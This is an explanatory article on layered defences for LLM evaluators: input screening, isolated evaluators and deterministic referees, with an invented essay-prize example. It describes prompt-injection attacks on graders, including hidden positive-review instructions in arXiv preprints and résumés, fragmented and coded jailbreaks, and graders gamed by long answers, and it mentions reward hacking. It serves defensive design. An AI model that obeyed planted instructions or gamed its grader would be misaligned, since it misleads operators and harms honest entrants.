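# Layered defences for LLM-based evaluators: input screening, isolated evaluators and deterministic referees

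## What an LLM evaluator is, and why one model should not do everything

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. Organisations use LLMs to write and, increasingly, to judge, for example to mark essays, sort job applications, read court filings, review scientific papers or compare the answers of other models. An LLM used to judge is an evaluator, which the research literature usually calls "LLM-as-a-judge". The text or file that someone sends in for judgement is the submission.

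The person who sends a submission usually cares about the result and can put anything in the file, including sentences addressed to the model. If one model reads the submission, looks for tricks, scores it and announces the outcome, the sender has a single point to attack. A more cautious design divides the job. One component screens the submission, and processing stops if that component flags it. A model with no other powers evaluates whatever passes, and ordinary program code works out the result.

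### The evaluator as a function

A compact definition comes from Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey for which they went through 863 works and picked 45 for detailed review. In slightly simplified notation, they write an evaluator as

R = P(X, C)

where X is the submission, C is the evaluation context, P is the language model and R is the judgement that comes back. The context holds what the operator supplies: the task, the criteria, perhaps a few marked examples, the form that the answer should take. If X contains one submission, the model gives an absolute score. If it contains two, the model picks the better one, and with more than two it produces a ranking. R can be a number, a label, an order of preference or a written explanation. The judgement thus depends on two inputs, and the operator controls only one of them.

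Take an invented example, an essay prize with 10,000 entries. The rubric lists four criteria, each worth 1 to 5 points, and the organisers have promised written feedback to every entrant. Of the entries, 9,900 are honest and 100 carry a planted instruction, which is a command placed in a submission and addressed to the model that will read it. The organisers do not know which 100 these are. (One in a hundred is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic, not an estimate of how many entrants cheat.)

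The simplest evaluator for this prize is a few lines of code that paste the rubric and one essay into a single prompt, send it to a model and receive a single reply with the scores and feedback. The code does this 10,000 times and sorts the totals.

Researchers test evaluators in much the same form. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 898 papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Every model received the same review prompt, adjusted only for each conference's rating scale, and returned one structured reply with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, a rating and a confidence score. The models reviewed the original of each paper and a copy with a hidden instruction to the reviewing model. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference between the two ratings was due to the instruction.

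### One stream of text

In the formula, X and C are separate arguments. In the prompt they are one string, and the trouble follows from that.

The operator's code joins the rubric and the essay into one string. The model's software then cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that the same conversion applies to the whole string, so the word "should" gets the same numbers whether the organisers or an entrant wrote it. The model next combines information from all positions in the string, with rubric and essay feeding into the same sums, and predicts the reply one token at a time. Because developers train models to follow instructions, a sentence in the essay that reads like an instruction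 can steer the reply as a sentence in the rubric does. Finally, the operator's code extracts the scores from the reply and records them as though only the rubric had governed them.

In prompt injection, text in a model's input makes the model follow the writer of that text instead of its operator. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He wrote that an LLM makes no distinction between data and instructions and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

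David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into an ordinary input field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database engine never interprets that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly. He would rather designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with privileges that an outsider manages to use for their own ends. In one of his examples, the evaluator is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate's CV contains hidden text asking for an interview. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

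The obvious fix is to mark off the essay with delimiters or tags, or to warn the model that what follows is only data. This helps somewhat. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such markings are useful engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary. One reason is that a model may give the markings less weight than the operator intended. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, and much less from its label. Developers can also put the instructions in the system prompt (the slot reserved for their standing instructions) and the data in the user's message. That split fell short on all nine models tested in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), none of which had a dedicated mechanism for telling the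 two apart. Those models are now old, but the finding explains why later work turned to training and model design.

Training helps more than labels. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), describes training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and text from outside tools comes last. They trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between these levels while an attacking model kept generating harder ones. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attempts to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still worked. The tests covered instruction conflicts in general, not essay scoring, so the figures are better evidence that training would help the prize organisers than of how much it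 would help.

A deeper defence changes the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the embeddings of data, so that the same word is represented by different numbers in data and in instructions. Models with this change separated data from instructions better, even without dedicated safety training. But an operator who buys access to someone else's model cannot make this change, and it does not guarantee complete separation.

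Whether any amount of training could supply the guarantee is a question for theory, and Pant and colleagues argue that it could not. Their argument starts from a detector that sees the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and must work out whether the text came from the operator or from an outsider. If the two are equally common, the best possible detector has an error rate of

½ × (1 − TV)

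where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ inside the model. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. The error disappears only when the overlap does, and since operators and outsiders use the same everyday words, the raw embeddings always overlap.

The result is less final than it may sound. For the model's later layers, where the numbers for a word depend on the words around it, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. They also rule out only perfect protection, which says little about how often a good model will fail. And their theorem concerns decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool, which should not change with the mere encoding of a text, whereas an essay's score ought to depend on the essay. For the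 design of an evaluator, the most useful part is an exception. The theorem does not apply where a mechanism outside the model takes the decision. (Code that merely passes on the model's score would be outside the model in name only.)

### Planted instructions and content manipulation

An entrant can also raise a score through content manipulation, which means using wording, style or argument to influence the judgement without giving the model a command. Al Masoud and colleagues report that LLM evaluators tend to favour long answers, and that fluency, formatting and rhetorical structure can raise a rating whether or not the content is correct. Persuasive language can have the same effect.

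The two call for different defences. A command to the marking model does not belong in an essay about, say, river pollution, so a screening component can look for one. Polish and length are not such clear signs, because good essays are often polished and long too, and a screen strict enough to catch the manipulators would also reject many of the best entries.

Some failures don't fit neatly into either of these two categories. Al Masoud and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and others in which evaluators that verify answers to problems wrongly passed trivial, nearly empty answers in as many as 80 to 90% of cases. These answers contained no commands to the evaluator and no arguments that could sway it.

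Many wrong scores, however, involve no attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) points out that innocent text, such as a leftover to-do note or a formatting hint, can look like an instruction. An honest entrant might, for example, forget to delete a tutor's comment ("expand this paragraph") from an essay. Evaluators also have biases. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B rated NeurIPS papers with no hidden instructions 2.43 points higher on average than human reviewers did, on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.4 rated both sets of ICLR papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers did.

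### The hidden prompts of July 2025

Planted instructions came to wide attention through scientific publishing. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints (papers not yet formally peer reviewed) on the public server arXiv contained hidden prompts telling AI tools to give them good reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) ran his own searches and found 18 such papers.

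Ten of the 18 asked for a positive review, and two of those ten also asked the reviewer to leave out the negatives. Three asked for a recommendation to accept the paper, and another two asked for both a positive review and a recommendation to accept. The remaining three outlined the whole review, with strengths to praise and minor, easily fixed weaknesses to mention. In each case, a human reader would have seen nothing unusual on the page.

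Lin treats the count as a lower bound because authors could plant an instruction in the copy they submit to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. His searches would find only the instructions that authors forgot to remove. He found no cases on four other preprint servers. The wording was often nearly identical across papers, which suggests that authors copied from one another.

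One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence with good reason, since a trap would work just as well with a neutral instruction, and these instructions all favoured the author. According to Li and colleagues, the ICLR conference's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct.

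The count records attempts and does not show whether any of them changed a real review. The evidence on that comes from experiments. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used about a thousand LLM reviews of 2024 ICLR papers and found that very simple planted instructions could raise acceptance to as much as 100%. He also found that many of the models favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway. If a model already accepts 95 papers in 100, a hidden instruction can add at most five, so the 100% figure makes the effect look larger than it is.

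Li and colleagues avoid this by looking only at papers that a model had originally rated below 8 out of 10. The hidden instruction still raised a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings, and the effect varied sharply between model families. The prompt around the submission also matters. In an informal test by Lin, hidden prompts had no effect when the user had explicitly asked the model for critical comments.

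### Dividing the work

An operator therefore has to expect that some submissions will fool the evaluator. Adding one defence to one model does little to prevent this. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise tests by Maloyan and Namiot in which attackers evaded individual defences 32 to 67% of the time. A committee of seven different models did best, but 10 to 19% of attacks still succeeded. The exact rates are dated because the models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced.

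David C advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards (ordinary code that limits what the system can do) than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. Suppose the essay prize ignored this advice and let one model read the entries, score them, write the feedback, keep the ranking and e-mail the winners. A single successful planted instruction could then affect other entrants' scores and letters as well as those of the essay that contained it.

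The divided pipeline begins with an input reviewer, a separate component that examines each submission before the evaluator does, to keep planted instructions from reaching it, and returns only whether to flag the submission. The evaluator could in principle do this check itself, but a planted command that succeeded could then make it award points. A command that succeeds against the input reviewer can at most get the submission passed on to the evaluator. The reviewer may still let a manipulated submission through (a miss) or flag an honest one (a false alarm). In the essay prize, there are 100 manipulated submissions it could miss and 9,900 honest ones it could wrongly flag.

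When the input reviewer flags an essay, processing ends (the short-circuit) and no later component receives the text. Sending the essay on to the evaluator with a warning attached would be a mistake, because the model would receive the warning and the planted instruction in the same input and might still follow the instruction.

Some planted instructions will get past the input reviewer, so the system uses an isolated evaluator to limit the damage they can do. This evaluator has no tools, memory or secrets, and its output reaches the rest of the system only through fixed fields. The operator defines the fields, their types and their permitted values in an output contract. For the prize, these could be four whole numbers from 1 to 5 and one block of feedback. A planted instruction can still produce false scores and false feedback for one essay, but it cannot affect the other 9,999 entries.

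The last component is the referee, ordinary program code that checks the evaluator's output against the contract, then adds up the scores and computes the result by fixed rules. It catches a missing field, a score of 6 on a five-point scale, or a reply that names a winner instead of filling in the numbers. Guo and colleagues similarly used small Python programs to grade answers when they built their training data, because LLM judges are prone to reward hacking, in which a model in training finds shortcuts to a high grade without doing the task. But this worked only because they chose tasks that a program can grade. No program can establish whether an essay argues well, so the prize still needs its evaluator, and the referee will accept any score that follows the rules, even a wrong one. That includes a 5 given for length and polish, since content manipulation can pass through all four stages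 without breaking a rule.

Written feedback adds another difficulty, because code can check that a score is one of five permitted values but cannot check a paragraph of advice that way. The organisers have promised entrants 10,000 of these paragraphs, and if an entrant's planted instruction reaches the evaluator, it can influence the feedback that entrant receives.

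## Screening what users send

The input reviewer looks for text that addresses the marking model or that a human reader could not see. The essay prize needs this check 10,000 times, so the cheap checks should come first, and the expensive ones should run only where a doubt remains. In order, the program should:

1. extract the text from the file
2. compare it with what a person would see on the page
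3. normalise the characters, so that disguised spellings of a word become the same word
4. apply fixed rules
5. run a trained classifier
6. ask a language model about the cases that are still unclear

Any step can flag the essay, and the remaining steps then do not run.

### What a person would see

A PDF can contain text that software extracts but that never appears on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with an algebra quiz. He made two versions that looked identical in print, each with five problems and an optional challenge. One version also had a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, in the extractable text only. He gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both assistants solved the sixth problem when given the altered file, and neither added one when given the clean file.

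Both assistants also noted that the extra problem was missing from the printed page. Codex stated that it treats embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, but solved the problem anyway. Howard ran each combination only once, so his test can't provide a failure rate. It does show that wording alone is a poor guide, because a reviewer looking for suspicious phrases would have found a normal algebra problem whose only fault was that students couldn't see it.

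*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports the largest test of page-against-text comparison, using 196,682 real résumés that the recruitment company hireEZ had gathered over six and a half years. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built two detectors. For each piece of text in the PDF, the rule-based detector measures the font size, the colour difference from the background, the pixel variation in that area and the amount of visible ink. If something looks hidden, a language model reads that excerpt and decides whether it is attempted manipulation or an accident. The image detector turns every page into a picture, gives a model the pictures and the extracted text, and asks it what is in the text but not in the pictures.

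The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per résumé, while the image detector took 24.82 seconds and cost $0.0134. If essays cost about the same as résumés, the prize organisers would pay $1 to screen all 10,000 entries with the rule-based detector and $134 with the image detector. Screening all the entries one after another would take just under four hours with the rule-based detector and almost three days with the image detector.

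The image detector costs more but raises somewhat fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 92.7% of its flags were correct, against 86.1% for the rule-based detector. The rule-based detector wrongly flagged decorative text in the background colour and watermark fragments left behind by conversion software, while the image detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. When both flagged a résumé, they were right in all 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand. When only one did, the rule-based detector was right in 60 of 100 cases and the image detector in 41 of 85.

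Much less is known about misses. The researchers also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. That would be about 1,800 résumés, twice as many as the two detectors had flagged between them.

Checking a page for signs of hidden text does not require software. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication about web search, reported that in July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with hidden text addressed to AI models. The court was working on paper and noticed that his filings had more white space than usual.

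An operator can also remove hidden text as well as detect it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a program that keeps only what a browser would display and discards hidden elements, comments and metadata. For the prize, it makes sense to do both, since hidden text that looks deliberate is a reason to flag the essay, while a stray watermark can just be removed. Either way, the evaluator should receive the text that the reviewer checked and never the original file, which would still contain the hidden text.

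### Normalising characters and applying rules

Computers treat the Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic look-alike as different characters. A rule that searches for a word will miss it if the writer has swapped in a look-alike or put an invisible character in the middle. Barach's program therefore deletes invisible formatting characters and converts look-alikes to Latin letters before it applies any rules. This takes almost no computation, but the conversion can damage an honest essay that quotes Greek or Russian. A prize with multilingual entries might therefore convert a copy for the rules to search and leave the quotations unchanged in the text the evaluator reads.

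The rules are patterns that match text addressed to the evaluator rather than text about the topic. Barach's patterns cover attempts to override earlier instructions, to dictate a score or decision, to keep something secret from the user and to imitate the markers that separate the parts of a prompt. Rules run in a fraction of a second and always give the same result for the same text. If an entrant complains, the organisers can say which rule the essay triggered.

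A maximum length is another useful rule. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested a commercial evaluation service from Alibaba Cloud and found that padding one flawed answer with irrelevant text moved its overall score between roughly 4 and 8 out of 10. A single example can't establish how large the effect usually is, but a length limit is a simple precaution.

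One odd character should not condemn an essay, so a program needs a way to add up weak signs. Barach gives each finding a weight, w, and starts the risk score, r, at the weight of the most serious one. Each further finding then counts at half strength:

new r = r + ½ × w × (1 − r)

The program labels a file suspicious at a score of 0.30 and malicious at 0.70. Suppose a weak finding has a weight of 0.2 (an illustrative value; the formula works the same way with others).

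One such finding gives a score of 0.20, two give 0.28, and it takes eleven to reach 0.70. Barach wanted to prevent files from being condemned only for having many weak signs. The formula makes the score rise slowly as weak signs add up, but a file with enough of them can still be condemned.

Rules fail when an attacker rephrases. Barach tested his program on 104 synthetic documents, some containing paraphrases chosen to avoid his own patterns. It flagged 94.4% of the manipulated documents and none of the clean ones. With only the cleaning steps and rules in place, 16.7% of the attacks still worked. These figures need caution because he wrote both the rules and the attacks, and used a simulation in place of the screening model. Every attack that escaped detection was in plain view on the page. An attacker who avoids the checks for hidden text therefore risks being noticed by a human reader,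 but only if the organisers have people read the essays.

Rules also flag harmless text, such as an essay about AI security that quotes a planted instruction to discuss it, or a short story in which a character orders someone to forget everything they were told.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, here "manipulated" and "honest". It can detect a paraphrase that no rule covers, as long as the paraphrase resembles something in its training data. It usually returns a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which text is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more manipulated text but also flags more honest text.

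Zhang and colleagues tried three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 were manipulated. PromptGuard, a small classifier, took only 0.03 seconds per résumé but found just 5 of the 100. PromptArmor, which simply asks a language model, found 7. DataSentinel, a language model specially trained for the task, found 87, but only by flagging almost every résumé.

These poor results partly reflect the choice of test cases. The researchers used 100 manipulated résumés that both of their own detectors had flagged for hidden text, and over 90% of the hidden text they found in résumés contained no instructions. It was mostly skills, job requirements and invented experience that applicants had hidden to match keyword searches. PromptGuard and PromptArmor look for commands, so there was little for them to find. An operator should decide which kind of manipulation matters before buying a classifier,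 and test the classifier on the kind of submissions it will receive.

The most thorough tests of classifiers as a screen come from work on a related problem, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained classifiers to stop them. The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is permitted and forbidden. A language model used the list to write thousands of examples of both kinds. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreak techniques, then trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model replies.

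In a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system, 14% succeeded against a model with only its ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

The prototype that provided this protection also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. At that rate, the essay prize would turn away some 4,350 honest entrants. A later version, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and still blocked more than 95% of a new set of automated attempts. It also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

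The prize organisers could use the same method, listing quotations of planted instructions as permitted and messages to the marker as forbidden. They are unlikely to get results as good, because a planted instruction can appear in an essay about anything, while a request for help with a chemical weapon has a recognisable subject. The output classifier would be even harder to adapt. It can recognise dangerous instructions from the text of a reply, but a score of 5 obtained by manipulation looks the same as a 5 given to a good essay.

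### Asking a language model

A language model can use context in a way that rules cannot. For example, it may detect that an essay quotes an instruction only to criticise it. But it is the slowest and most expensive screening method, and small changes in wording can change its answer.

The idea of a separate reviewing model goes back at least to 2022, when Stuart Armstrong and R. Gorman proposed "GPT-Eliezer". Schulhoff reproduces their prompt in *Separate LLM Evaluation*. Armstrong and Gorman ask the model to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and tell it that malicious hackers wrote some of the prompts it will see. The model must say whether each prompt may be sent to a chatbot. Schulhoff calls the method quite successful but gives no figures.

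Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a framework for testing attacks and defences on LLM evaluators. One of its eight defences is a simple reviewing model, for which they cite GPT-Eliezer. They compared the defences on evaluators that judge machine translations in six language directions. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest use preserved |
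|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Perplexity filter, by section | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Reviewing model | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters around the submission | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the submission | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Added warning in the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured prompt with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Re-tokenisation splits words into different pieces than usual, which can break up an attack but also garbles honest text. For the two filters and the reviewing model, the last column gives the share of honest submissions they let through. For the other five, it measures how well they preserved the evaluator's normal scores.

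The defences that left honest submissions alone barely reduced the attacks, and those that stopped many attacks also did a lot of damage to honest submissions. The reviewing model had the best balance of the eight, yet it rejected a third of honest submissions, which would be 3,300 people in the essay prize. Its results also varied widely between languages, and none of the attackers knew which defence they faced. The table therefore supports using a reviewing model only if it is better designed than this simple one, and perhaps only for a small share of submissions.

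One attempt at a better design imitates a trial. In Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*,

 one model argues that a prompt is harmless, another argues that it is an attack, and a third reads both arguments and decides. The comparison was a single model that decides alone. Both arrangements used small models that can run on an ordinary computer. The test material included 5,000 attacks from a public contest and 330 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

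| Model | Attacks caught, single | Attacks caught, court | Harmless passed, single | Harmless passed, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The trial generally lowered false alarms but missed more attacks, and it required three model calls instead of one. Phi-4-mini was the exception, but it caught so few attacks with either procedure that the improvement hardly matters. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of procedure. Wu and Maslowski tested only fixed, single prompts, so an attacker who adapts would probably do better against all six combinations.

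### Combining them in a cascade

In a cascade, a reviewer that uses little compute checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a better one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a closer look, not a rejection.

Suppose the prize's rules and classifier flag 95 of the 100 manipulated essays and 10% of the 9,900 honest ones. A language model then reads these 1,085 essays instead of all 10,000. If it confirms 90 of the 95 manipulated essays and wrongly confirms 198 of the 990 honest ones, the cascade catches 90% of the manipulation and flags 2% of honest entrants. The threshold for flagging an essay in the first stage should be low, because the model cannot catch the five manipulated essays that the first stage passed, however good it is.

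Zhang and colleagues used this arrangement in their rule-based detector, which sent only about 2% of résumés to the language model. The model read just the suspicious excerpts from those résumés, which explains most of the price difference between this detector and the image detector.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of Anthropic's jailbreak defence, in which a small classifier screens traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Together with other efficiency gains, this cut the computation to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier had required. Paid testers found serious weaknesses at about the same rate as before, roughly nine per million attempts.

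The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the protected model already produces internally. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation the single classifier needed. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. That is impressive for a screen, but an operator who rents a model usually has no access to its internal numbers. Experts outside the paid programme also broke the earlier two-stage version, though it took considerable effort and automated tools.

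### A flag and no prose

Whichever reviewer an operator chooses, it should return only one of two values, flagged or not flagged, to the rest of the system. Rules and classifiers produce little else anyway, but a language model can write anything, and its explanation may repeat an instruction planted in the submission it has read. If the program then adds that explanation to the evaluator's prompt, the evaluator is more likely to trust the instruction there than in the submission.

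With only two permitted values, the program can also treat any other reply as an error.

Under GPT-Eliezer's prompt, the model answers yes or no and then explains, so the explanation cannot influence the answer. A model can instead reason first and give its flag last, provided the program discards the reasoning. It is uncertain whether reasoning first improves detection. Wu and Maslowski suspect that their single model caught more attacks than the court partly because it settled on a verdict early.

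Staff who look into a flagged essay need more information than the flag itself. Zhang and colleagues' detectors record the suspicious excerpt, which lets a person check a case quickly. The program can keep such excerpts in a separate record for staff, as long as it never feeds them to another model.

### Reviewing conversations

Some submissions arrive in pieces. An applicant may answer an automated interviewer over twenty messages, or a player may send one move at a time. If the reviewer checks each message separately, an attacker can spread an instruction over several messages, none of which looks suspicious.

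Anthropic's original classifiers examined prompts and replies separately, and Cunningham and colleagues report two kinds of attack that got past them. In one, the attacker scattered fragments of a harmful request across a longer text. In the other, the reply used coded language that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. To catch both, they built a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. With so few successes, the difference could be due to chance, although the reason for expecting an improvement is sound.

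Each message still needs its own check even when the whole conversation is checked, because the program has to decide on each message before the evaluator reads it. A detector can also miss a short instruction in a long text. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason general detectors do poorly on résumés, and their own image detector likewise missed details in long documents.

Doing both takes more computation than it may seem. A reviewer that rereads everything after each of n messages reads n(n + 1)/2 messages in total, so it reads 210 messages over a 20-message conversation. Providers can reduce this by storing the work already done on earlier messages, as Anthropic does. It takes less computation to run rules and a classifier on the full conversation each time and call a language model only when they find something.

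### Can one model guard another?

Lakera, a company that sells protection against prompt injection, rejects using a language model as a reviewer. Such a model follows instructions just as the evaluator does, so an attacker can write instructions for the reviewer too. The programmer Simon Willison raised the same objection in 2022. Lakera adds that these reviewers perform well on fixed tests but get worse once attackers adapt. Their failures are also hard to notice, because a reviewer under an attacker's control reports no problem and the logs look normal. The company recommends purpose-built classifiers, which do not follow instructions and give the same answer to the same input.

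The objection is correct about language models, but it makes classifiers sound safer than they are. An attacker cannot give a classifier orders but can still find wording it does not recognise. According to Wu and Maslowski, Lakera's product scored about 92.5% on the company's own benchmark. The two categories also overlap, since Anthropic's classifiers are language models fine-tuned for this one task. Lakera has an interest in the question, and its article contains no measurements to settle it.

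A stronger answer to Lakera is that an unreliable filter can still be worth having, as long as nothing depends on it alone. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, which have holes in different places. Barach likewise recommends filters as an additional layer, but not as the control an operator relies on. In the essay prize, a planted instruction that manipulates the reviewer does no more harm than one the reviewer simply misses, because the isolated evaluator comes next. The benefit shrinks if the same wording works on both models, and disappears if the organisers give the evaluator more powers because they believe the reviewer has made its input safe.

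A good screen may also push attackers towards other parts of the system. In Anthropic's first test, the most successful participants mostly exploited the language model that graded their results, rather than defeating the classifiers. For instance, they produced very long answers that collected points through volume. This is worrying for an essay prize, where the screen is supposed to protect the grader.

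### Most flagged essays are honest

The cascade described above catches 90 of the 100 manipulated essays and flags 2% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 198. That makes 288 flagged essays, of which only 31% are manipulated. More generally, the share of flags that are correct is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of submissions that are manipulated, c is the share of those that the reviewer catches and f is the share of honest submissions that it flags. Because honest essays outnumber manipulated ones by 99 to 1, f matters far more than c. A reviewer that caught all 100 manipulated essays, with the same false alarms, would raise the share only to 34%. To make nine flags in ten correct while still catching 90, the organisers would have to cut false alarms from 198 to 10, or about 0.1% of honest essays.

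The assumption that 1% of entries are manipulated matches the findings of Zhang and colleagues, whose rule-based detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés. The share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. (The paper's abstract mentions only the rise.) Even as the share fell, the number of manipulated résumés on hireEZ's matching service kept growing because more people applied.

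For planted instructions, however, 1% is much too high. Most of the résumés that Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes as containing hidden instructions contained only hidden keywords. Actual instructions made up 9.5% of the cases in one of the study's two collections and 4.3% in the other, or about 140 résumés in total, which is 7 in every 10,000. If essay writers behaved like these applicants, the same reviewer would catch about 6 planted instructions in 10,000 essays and flag 200 honest essays, so only 3% of its flags would be correct.

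## Stopping when a submission is flagged

The cascade flags 288 of the 10,000 essays. The code that decides what happens to them is short:

```
verdict = review(essay)

if verdict == CLEAN:
    reply = evaluate(essay)
    record(referee(reply))
else:
    hold(entry_number, reason_code)
    send(standard_notice)
```

The program calls the evaluator in only one place, on the branch that runs when the reviewer's verdict is "clean". If the reviewer times out or returns a word the program doesn't recognise, the program holds the essay. A version that tested for "flagged" instead would send that essay to the evaluator.

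### Before the evaluator or alongside it

The reviewer in this code is blocking, which means the evaluator cannot start until the reviewer finishes. A program can instead start both at once and cancel the evaluator if the reviewer flags the text.

OpenAI's Agents SDK supports both arrangements. It is a toolkit for building agents, programs in which a language model can use tools and work through several steps. In the SDK, an input reviewer is called an input guardrail, and a flag raises an error that halts the run. The guardrail runs in parallel with the model unless the developer changes a setting, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*.

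Parallel review saves time on honest submissions. If the reviewer takes half a second and the evaluator four seconds, an honest user waits 4.5 seconds with blocking review and 4 seconds with parallel review. inDepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, a tutorial for programmers, estimates that a language model used as a reviewer adds 200 to 800 milliseconds. People notice such a delay in conversation, but it doesn't matter for an essay prize. The cascade sends only 1,085 essays to a language model, so even at 800 milliseconds each, review adds less than 15 minutes in total.

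Blocking review saves money because the evaluator never runs on flagged text. For the prize, it saves at most 288 evaluator calls in 10,000, or just under 3% of the bill.

The more important difference is that with parallel review, as OpenAI warns, the model may have run tools before the guardrail stops it. Cancelling the run does not undo what those tools did, such as sending an e-mail. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the main agent is too costly or risky, and parallel review when speed matters more than wasted work.

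Parallel review is less dangerous with an isolated evaluator because the evaluator has no tools, provided the program withholds the scores until the reviewer has answered. This is easy to get wrong, for instance by saving each score as soon as it arrives. The extra speed doesn't benefit the prize, so it should use blocking review.

An automated interviewer could combine the two, with fast rules that block and a slower model that runs in parallel. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library supports this. According to its *Quickstart*, "preflight" checks run before the model call and "input" checks run at the same time as the call. But the *Quickstart* uses jailbreak detection as its example of an input check, so a developer who copies the example lets the model read a possible attack while the check is still running.

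Two limits of the Agents SDK could leave an essay unchecked. An input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first in the chain. If one agent receives the entries and hands each essay to a second agent for scoring, a guardrail attached to the second agent never runs. Input guardrails also check only the initial input, so they would not cover text that a tool extracts from a file later. The developer needs a guardrail on the tool to check that text.

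The sample code needs checking too. Both of OpenAI's guides to the SDK show a guardrail meant to stop requests for help with maths homework, but one guide has the condition reversed, so its guardrail would let homework requests through and stop everything else. Testing adapted code with one clean and one manipulated submission before using it would catch this kind of error.

### When the reviewer gives no answer

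When a check breaks down, a system that fails closed withholds the result, while one that fails open continues as if the submission had passed.

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default, which means that if a guardrail cannot run, the library returns a clean result and continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", which is a misleading name when the system judges submissions from strangers. The documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of such an error. A typo in the settings could therefore switch off a check for all 10,000 essays, and the program would treat them all as clean. Developers can set the library to raise an error instead. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

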